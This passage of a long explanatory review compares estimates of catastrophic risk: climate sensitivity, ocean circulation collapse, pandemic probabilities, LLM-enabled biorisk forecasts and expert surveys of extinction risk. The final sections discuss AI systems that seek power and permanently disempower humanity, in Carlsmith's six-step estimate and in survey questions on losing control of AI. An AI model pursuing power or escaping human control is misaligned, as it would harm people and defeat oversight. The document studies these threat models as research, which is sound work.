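| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature and energy trends | Transient response | 1.9–2.6 °C (90% range) |
| Boardman and colleagues | Temperature record to 2024 | Transient response | 1.81 °C (90% range 1.28–2.33) |

### What the published ranges leave out

In 2024, before most of these studies appeared, Sherwood and Forest warned that researchers kept publishing ranges that were too narrow. A typical study chose one plausible way to relate the observations to sensitivity, then calculated the uncertainty as if that choice were correct. They argued that researchers should average over the reasonable alternatives and allow for faults that the alternatives share. They found this problem in every study they reviewed since 2020 that tried to calculate probabilities. They also saw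 no consensus among the credible studies on whether estimates of sensitivity should go up or down.

Sherwood had led the 2020 assessment, so he was also defending his own result. He criticized, among others, Nicholas Lewis, who had revised the assessment in 2022 and got a lower and narrower range. Sherwood and Forest said that Lewis had used evidence selectively and that his changes were different choices, not corrections of errors. In a 2025 reply, Lewis maintained that the errors were real and that the 2020 method had underestimated how well the historical evidence fitted high sensitivities.

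The warning applies to both sides of the newer dispute. The satellite studies depend on a relationship across a few dozen models, many of which share assumptions and code. Cooper and colleagues made a more serious attempt to include structural uncertainty by testing several reconstructions and five models, but those models may share errors in how they simulate clouds. Their calculation also uses more kinds of evidence than the satellite studies, so it gives the better single estimate, though it does not yet justify treating 4 °C as a firm upper limit. The IPCC's wider range remains safer to use until a new assessment combines the satellite trends with the corrected past climates.

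### The highest emissions became less plausible

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide, so total warming also depends on how much people emit. For years, many studies of severe climate change used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which heating from human activity reaches about 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Researchers often described this scenario as "business as usual". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Sherwood and colleagues, who included Hausfather, called the scenario a worst case.

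In 2021 the IPCC said the likelihood of such high emissions was low, given recent developments in the energy sector. The team designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, has since judged that level implausible. Gyuleva and colleagues use a middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, as the closest to what is happening.

This change matters more for warming this century than the dispute over sensitivity does. With the 2020 sensitivity estimate, the 66% range for warming by late this century is about 2.0 to 2.9 °C above pre-industrial levels under the medium scenario RCP4.5 and 3.6 to 4.8 °C under RCP8.5, so the two ranges do not overlap. Cooper and colleagues' corrections for past patterns lower the median warming under SSP2-4.5 by only 0.2 °C, from 2.7 to 2.5 °C.

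The revision partly reflects a change in the hazard, because renewable energy became cheaper and governments adopted climate policies. It also corrects the misuse of the scenario as a forecast. It does not depend on new knowledge about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

Lower emissions make extreme warming less likely but do not rule it out. Sherwood and Forest point out that climate sensitivity does not cover the risk that warming will release more carbon from soils and forests, or that it will trigger tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Cooper and colleagues add that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could eventually set off cloud feedbacks like those of the Pliocene.

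### Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known tipping point is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. The water sinks in the far north because it is cold and salty. Rain and melting ice dilute it, which can slow the circulation. A slower circulation then brings less salt north, which slows it further. Even if climate sensitivity is average, the circulation could collapse, which would cool north-western Europe and shift the tropical rains on which many farmers depend.

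In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely" under the scenarios it considered, its term for a probability of at most 10%. In 2021 it expressed "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. "Medium confidence" is a rating of the evidence, not a probability, so although the later wording sounds less reassuring, it doesn't show that the probability rose by any particular amount.

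In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures since 1870 to predict that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. The next year Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the data and assumptions behind this kind of forecast, and the predicted dates ran from 2050 to 8065. That range is too wide to be useful, though the temperature record may still contain a warning sign.

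Studies published in 2025 gave different impressions partly because they covered different periods and kinds of collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Jonathan Baker and colleagues used 34 climate models to simulate extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water. The circulation weakened in every model but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The team concluded that a complete collapse this century was unlikely.

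Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues instead looked at model runs that continued well beyond 2100. The deep northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with medium emissions and 25% with low emissions. In many of these runs the decisive change, a failure of winter mixing in the northern seas, came within the next few decades, and the shutdown followed later.

Those percentages are shares of a small set of model runs, not probabilities for the real ocean, and many of the models leave out meltwater from Greenland. The runs still show why a low probability of collapse by 2100 is an incomplete measure of the danger, because the circulation could pass the point of no return this century and shut down in the next.

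## Pandemic estimates since 2020

After the pandemic began in 2020, forecasters could compare their estimates with a real event. Several groups then published probabilities for the next pandemic, some of which seemed alarmingly high. The probabilities in one widely quoted set turned out to be about twice as high as they should have been.

### How far one event should move an estimate

The studies available in 2019 implied that an influenza pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 had an annual probability between 0.5% and 2.3%, or a 5% to 21% chance over ten years. A forecaster who thought the two ends of that range equally likely to be right would have estimated an average annual probability of 1.4%. Such a pandemic is about four times as likely to start within the decade under the higher figure, so if one occurs, the forecaster's average should rise to about 2%.

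COVID-19 has a larger effect on an estimate made by simply counting past pandemics. In roughly 300 years of influenza records, only the 1918 pandemic killed a larger share of the world's population than COVID-19 did. Adding COVID-19 raises the count of pandemics at least that deadly from one to two, and the annual rate from 0.33% to 0.67%. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 0.008–1.9% before and 0.08–2.4% after. The doubling also depends on setting the threshold at the share of the population that COVID-19 killed. With a threshold of 0.03%, the count goes from seven to eight and the rate from 2.3% to 2.7%.

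### The epidemic record since 1600, and a correction

Marani and colleagues left COVID-19 out of the data they used to estimate severity. They fitted their curve, a generalised Pareto distribution, only to epidemics up to 1945, because later vaccines and treatments changed how epidemics ended. For rare events, their method comes close to

annual probability = outbreaks per year × share of outbreaks that are this intense

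Marani and colleagues reported in an earlier conference abstract that the outbreak rate in their data varied ninefold, from about 0.4 to 3.6 a year. The projected rise of up to threefold in the annual probability comes from other research, not from extrapolating this record. That research found that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000 and linked this to environmental change. If outbreaks became three times as common, the probability calculated from the formula would triple.

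*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a 2025 critique, calls the WHO's claim that epidemics are becoming more frequent "poorly founded". Better testing can also make outbreaks seem more common, because doctors identify small ones they would once have missed.

The study became known for two inconsistent figures. Gavi's *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold* reported a 2% chance each year of a pandemic with a similar impact to COVID-19, and said this meant a 38% chance in a lifetime. A constant 2% a year would give a 78% chance over 75 years and 87% over 100.

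The 2% and 38% estimates refer to different events. The 2%, rounded from 1 in 59, is the chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's actual death rate, about 2.5 million reported deaths a year. The 38% is for the death rate COVID-19 might have reached unchecked, which Marani and colleagues took to be eight times as high. The 78% figure that also circulates comes from Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Will there be another pandemic in our lifetime*, which compounds its own modellers' estimate of 2% a year over 75 years.

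The original figures were also wrong. In March 2023 the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected paper gives much lower probabilities.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval, 2021 | Average interval, corrected | Chance in 100 years, 2021 | Chance in 100 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as observed | 59 years | 129 years | 82% | 54% |
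| COVID-19 unchecked (eight times as intense) | 209 years | 523 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same, with outbreaks three times as common | 70 years | 174 years | 76% | 44% |
| Influenza of 1918 to 1920 | 400 years | 879 years | 22% | 11% |

Both versions use the same severity curve, in which about 0.35% of outbreaks are as intense as the 1918 influenza. The original annual probability of 0.25% therefore implies about 0.7 outbreaks a year since 2000, and the corrected 0.11% implies about 0.3, so the correction seems to have lowered the estimated frequency of outbreaks. The corrected paper's first-page summary still gives the lifetime chance as 38%.

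Even the corrected interval for COVID-19 may be too short, because Marani and colleagues used reported deaths. Based on the WHO's estimate of 15 million excess deaths over two years, COVID-19 was nearly three times as intense as reported deaths suggest. On their curve, an epidemic of that intensity would occur about once in 270 years.

### Whether past averages can be trusted

An average of past death tolls is a poor guide if a few epidemics account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths. For large tolls, they modelled the chance of exceeding x deaths as proportional to

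x^(−1/ξ)

where ξ measures how fat the tail is. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Each tenfold step in deaths then adds about 2.4 times as much to the average as the step before it. If nothing limited the toll, the average would be infinite, as it is whenever ξ is 1 or more.

The size of the world's population limits how many people an epidemic can kill. Cirillo and Taleb built this limit into their calculation, which makes the expected toll finite. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, they got an average of 20.1 million deaths, about 45% higher than the historical average of 13.9 million. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb and his co-authors argued that forecasting a single number for a fat-tailed quantity like this makes no sense. Both papers address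 how severe large epidemics are when they happen, and neither estimates how often they happen.

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubted that the data could show such a fat tail. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a log-normal curve, which always has a finite average, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it fitted well. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's main tests on artificial data generated from this curve, the results looked much like those from the real epidemics. For the 21 deadliest epidemics, the tests could not distinguish the log-normal curve from the fatter-tailed one.

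Corral's objection refutes the claim that the data demonstrate an infinite average, but it doesn't make the historical average reliable. The log-normal curve with his fitted values has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of this comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping every toll at the world's population still leaves an average of about 14 million, nearly three times the historical average of 4.9 million.

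The old death tolls are unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether this affected their result by randomly changing each toll by up to 20% and by dropping up to seven epidemics, and the tail stayed fat. But 20% is a small error for such data, since their table lists anywhere from 17 million to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza. They also report that their findings hold with the low or the high estimate for every epidemic, which is a more convincing check.

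A more serious difficulty is that medicine has changed how deadly an epidemic can be. Cirillo and Taleb's table converts the sixth-century Plague of Justinian into 2.2 billion deaths at today's population, without accounting for antibiotics. Marani and colleagues' curve also describes epidemics that ended without vaccines or effective treatment, but they apply it to the present. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, a 2024 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a downward trend in epidemic deaths as a share of the population. But leaving out recent epidemics can also understate the danger. The 1945 cut-off excludes HIV/AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people.

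The older record is therefore better evidence that death tolls vary enormously than for any particular number. Extending the curve beyond the observed epidemics is even less reliable. In their conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once in 12,000 years on average, but they left the estimate out of the journal paper.

### Simulated pandemics

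Catastrophe modellers avoid some of these problems by simulating outbreaks under modern conditions. In a 2023 working paper from the Center for Global Development, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues put the annual probability of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3%. A 2025 update keeps that figure, which amounts to a 40 to 53% chance over 25 years. According to Ginkgo Biosecurity, the team's earlier estimate was 2.5 to 3.3%.

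The model generates 100,000 versions of the coming year. In each, it draws values for factors such as how easily a virus spreads, then simulates the spread through a world with realistic travel, health care and government responses. Madhav and colleagues count only natural outbreaks of certain viruses. They exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and also bacterial diseases, the last because treatments exist.

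Madhav and colleagues' headline figure, a 2 to 3% annual probability of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, is hard to match with their tables. They illustrate the size of COVID-19 with its 6.5 million reported deaths, but the tables give a 4.2% annual probability for a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people. In the tables, 2 to 3% corresponds to about 22 to 35 million deaths. The model also counts unreported deaths, and they suggest that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, but the tables give about 4% a year for a toll of that size. The headline figure would fit if COVID-19's full toll, including later and unreported deaths, were above 20 million.

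The confidence intervals are narrow, typically within 5 to 20% of the estimate, but they reflect only the randomness of the simulation. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty about the model's structure and about human behaviour in a very severe pandemic is much larger.

A newer model gives an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, about three and a half times the 720,000 that Fan and colleagues estimated for influenza in 2017. About half of the increase comes from coronaviruses, which the older estimate left out and which add 890,000 deaths a year. The rest comes from a higher influenza estimate of 1.6 million. The new model allows for unreported deaths and for changes in the world's population.

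Madhav and colleagues also show why such estimates tend to rise. They fitted a curve to animal-borne outbreaks from 1970 to 1995, then refitted it with data to 2010 and to 2020. Each time the curve's tail became heavier, meaning that very large outbreaks looked more likely. Outbreaks may have become worse, but a short record of a highly skewed hazard usually misses the largest events, so the tail would tend to get heavier as the record lengthened even if the hazard stayed the same.

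### How much of the increase rests on data

Annual probabilities make the studies easier to compare, although Marani and colleagues measure an epidemic's deaths per year and the other studies use total deaths.

| Source | As severe as COVID-19 | As severe as 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates available in 2019, influenza only | 0.5–2.3% | 0.5–1% |
| Marani and colleagues, 2021 | 1.7% | 0.25% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | 0.8% | 0.11% |
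| Madhav and colleagues, 2025 | 2–3% | About 0.7% |

Estimates for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic have not risen. The modellers' figure lies inside the insurers' old range, and the estimate from the historical record is below it. For a pandemic like COVID-19, the modellers' 2 to 3% is at or above the top of the earlier range. A forecaster who started in the middle of that range should have moved to roughly that figure after one such pandemic. Evidence also justified adding coronaviruses to the models, but much of it dates from the SARS outbreak of 2003, and modellers did not act on it until COVID-19 prompted them to.

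COVID-19 data account for little of the remaining change in estimates. Marani and colleagues excluded the pandemic from their severity curve. Cirillo and Taleb, writing in April 2020, listed it with 133,500 deaths, below the 200,000-death threshold for their tail estimate. Both teams could have produced almost the same results in 2019. The pandemic motivated researchers to do this work and the public to read it.

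Attention had more effect on which figures spread. Gavi's version combined an annual probability for one event with a lifetime probability for another. The World Bank used claims of rising risk to justify an extra $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion for preventing diseases from passing from animals to people. Ginkgo Biosecurity, which produced the simulations, also sells disease monitoring. *Global health 2050*, a report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, relies on estimates that Madhav and colleagues prepared for that commission, so it does not independently confirm them. Few of the people repeating the model's result have checked it, though none of this makes the model wrong.

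### Epidemics caused by people

The risk of an epidemic from a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack may be growing, because technology is making biology easier. In 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extended the American estimate of accident risk to the whole world, added deliberate misuse, and put the annual probability of a pandemic from this kind of research at 0.016% to 0.8%.

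*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examines how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might change the risk of epidemics caused by people. The study, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

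| Assumption | Experts' median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts thought these together would remove most of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar estimates of how AI would change the risk. But some of the experts came from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously.

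Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Someone who estimated the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test should then have moved to 1.5%, unless the early result also changed their mind about how much the test matters.

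Parry, Williams and colleagues found no such jump when they later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, after the o3 result was public (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Different people took part, so the match may be a coincidence. Respondents may also have doubted that a written test shows what someone can do in a laboratory, or have stayed close to a number already in circulation. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so respondents disagreed widely even though the median was stable.

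A laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site then let the forecasters check their predictions. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without LLMs and 27% with them, but 6.6% succeeded without them and 5.2% with them. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

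That small reduction seems about right. The percentages correspond to roughly five successes in one group and four in the other. That is strong evidence against the predicted 27%, but LLMs could still have doubled the success rate. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs let people with little training match or exceed experts on computer-based biology tasks. Hands-on skill may therefore be the remaining barrier. The trial tested that skill, but only with models that newer ones have since surpassed. Parry and colleagues asked how the risk would change if a repeat with newer models found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. In that scenario, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 rose to 0.7%.

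## Expert probabilities for extinction and for AI catastrophe, 1996 to 2026

Impact rates, soot estimates and sensitivity ranges measure different things, so nobody can use them directly to rank the hazards. Since the 1990s a few philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to compare hazards by a single measure, usually the probability that each will cause human extinction within a stated period. They have relied mostly on judgement, because scientists can count or model only some of the dangers. AI has ranked at or near the top of these comparisons since 2008.

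### Estimates by Leslie and Rees

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30%. If the risk were constant, that would be about 7% a century. Leslie reviewed many hazards, but in his estimate he also allowed for the doomsday argument, which isn't based on information about any of them.

The argument starts from the fact that roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion, because it lasts. Someone picked at random from everyone who ever lives has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. People alive today are in that early group. If they began by giving early extinction a 5% chance, they should now give it

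(0.05 × 1/2) / (0.05 × 1/2 + 0.95 × 1/2,000) ≈ 98%

The usual objection is that a history with 1,000 times as many people also offers 1,000 times as many chances to exist. If existing counts as evidence for the longer history, which philosophers still dispute, the two effects cancel and the probability goes back to 5%. Leslie thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet determined, and his estimate of 30% is far below what the example would suggest.

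Martin Rees, a British astronomer, wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that present civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. His estimate is compatible with Leslie's lower figure, because civilisation could collapse and leave many millions of survivors. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 25%. He defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and he set no deadline. None of the three derived his number from separate estimates for each hazard.

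### The Oxford conference survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire given to people attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Respondents gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
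|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

In the AI row, unusually, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. Respondents therefore seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would keep working against people until it had killed everyone, while a disease would die out before killing everyone.

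The sample was very small, and its members had chosen to attend the conference and to answer. Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the number of respondents. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the published medians are too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely when a questionnaire splits it into named parts, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

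People still quoted these estimates widely because for years there were almost no others. Readers paid less attention to the figure for nanotechnology weapons. These weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction in the 2008 estimates, but later lists seldom included them separately.

### Ord's table

The philosopher Toby Ord worked at the Oxford institute that published the survey. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each hazard within the next hundred years.

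| Hazard | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
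| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord counted extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. This is one reason his figures for nuclear war and climate change are much lower than many readers expect, and why they do not conflict with forecasts of billions of deaths from famine.

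The estimates in these rows rest on very different evidence. Astronomers' surveys and crater counts support the asteroid figure. For AI, Ord started from a view common among researchers he cited, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His total of 1 in 10 implies a 1 in 5 chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe, a number for which he had no observed frequency or physical model.

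Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. The total depends heavily on the AI estimate, since the other risks combine to about 9%, or 1 in 11. In a 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new table.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

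Leslie, Rees and Ord each gave a personal opinion, and the Oxford survey collected first guesses. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had identified superforecasters in earlier research, wanted to see what happened when people with different expertise had to defend their numbers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to questions about existential risk because feedback comes slowly and there are few good early signs of who is right.

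The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war and climate, as well as people who studied extinction risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to teams that mixed the two, and finally considered another team's arguments.

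The organisers could score the short-range questions in the normal way, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range ones. For those, they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Predicting other participants' answers well may be a sign of good judgement, but someone can do it and still be wrong about the world.

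According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. In the table, "domain experts" are specialists in each hazard.

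| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic was slightly more likely than an engineered one to cause a catastrophe, while the experts thought an engineered one was more likely. Both groups put the chance of a catastrophe from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes below 0.1%. The main risk questions did not include human-caused climate change as a separate cause.

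The Oxford respondents of 2008 also rated extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, although both of their medians were more than ten times as high as the superforecasters'. The AI specialists' 3% and the nuclear specialists' 0.55% give a similar ratio, but they come from different people. Ord's ratio is 100, partly because his figure for nuclear war is low. He puts the chance of any existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, less than a fifth of the nuclear specialists' figure for extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

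A median also hides most of the disagreement within each group. Many superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI close to zero, but some of those answers differed by several powers of ten. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that the answers came partly from a general view of how fragile the world is, not just from knowledge of each hazard.

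### Why months of argument changed so little

The two groups talked for four months and could earn money by persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much. They disagreed most about AI.

Ideal reasoners who trusted each other's competence would have moved their estimates closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would check their long-range forecasts soon. Some participants blame the format instead. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could change anyone's mind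 on such a complicated subject.

The format cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller follow-up produced a similar result. The Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, for about eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

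In the original tournament, the most and least worried participants had also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed largely about what would happen after those indicators resolved, so early events could do little to settle the dispute. When the superforecasters were asked to assume that AI roughly matching human abilities would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, from 0.38% to above 1.5%.

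How the participants were selected probably explains some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. These figures show that the experts were not a cross-section of their fields. Just over half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a commenter on the announcement speculated that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

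The unit of measurement can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, the organisers asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. People used to probabilities should be much less sensitive to this, as an Institute employee pointed out, but a far smaller effect would still be large. If asking for odds lowered the AI specialists' answers by a factor of only ten, their 3% would become 0.3%, which is below the superforecasters' median. When the announcement came out in 2023, the Institute had not yet tested the effect on specialists. (By mid-2025 the two groups had about equal records on 38 short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

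### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament included few AI specialists. Many more researchers have answered the surveys run since 2016 by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project in California, and a related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. The organisers contact people who have recently published at leading machine learning conferences.

One question has stayed nearly the same. Respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome is labeled "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

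| Survey | Respondents | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |

Response rates were 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and about 15% in 2023. The medians are too high if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, and too low if those researchers were less likely to respond because they were tired of being asked. The organisers drew the 2023 sample from six conferences and journals instead of two, so differences from earlier results may partly reflect the change in who was surveyed.

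The 5% also measures something different from the tournament's 3%. It is conditional on the machines existing, has no deadline and includes extremely bad outcomes short of extinction. In 2022 and 2023 the organisers asked randomly chosen groups of respondents more direct questions. The 2023 answers show how much the wording affects the estimates.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
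| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the last probability cannot be higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, so a difference in views between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

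Adding a limit of 100 years, however, did not change the median. Respondents may expect any danger to come within a century. They may also have used 5% as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about", which would explain why the number recurs. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large probabilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

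Wording affected the dates even more. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When other respondents were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of that 69-year gap seems to come from how the question was worded.

A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060. Researchers moved the expected arrival of such machines forward by 13 years but did not change their median probability of an extremely bad outcome. The two answers are consistent because that probability is conditional on the machines arriving, whatever the date. Faster progress would raise it only if it also made the result more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time for safety research.

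People who work on AI risk full-time give much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about the danger since the 2000s, surveyed about 117 of them, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their makers intended. Most had taken their jobs because they thought the risk was high, so their answers are better evidence of what the field believes than of how large the risk is.

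### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. He split the question into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. This gives critics more to examine than a single overall number would.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
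|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and understands its situation, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
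| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. This approach lets readers see which step they disagree with and recalculate the total. Someone who thinks unsafe systems would be easy to spot before anyone used them, for example, can lower the third step. The total is sensitive to such changes. Raising the third step from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% brings it to 10.6%, and few people could say with confidence that 40% is a better estimate for the fifth step than 55%.

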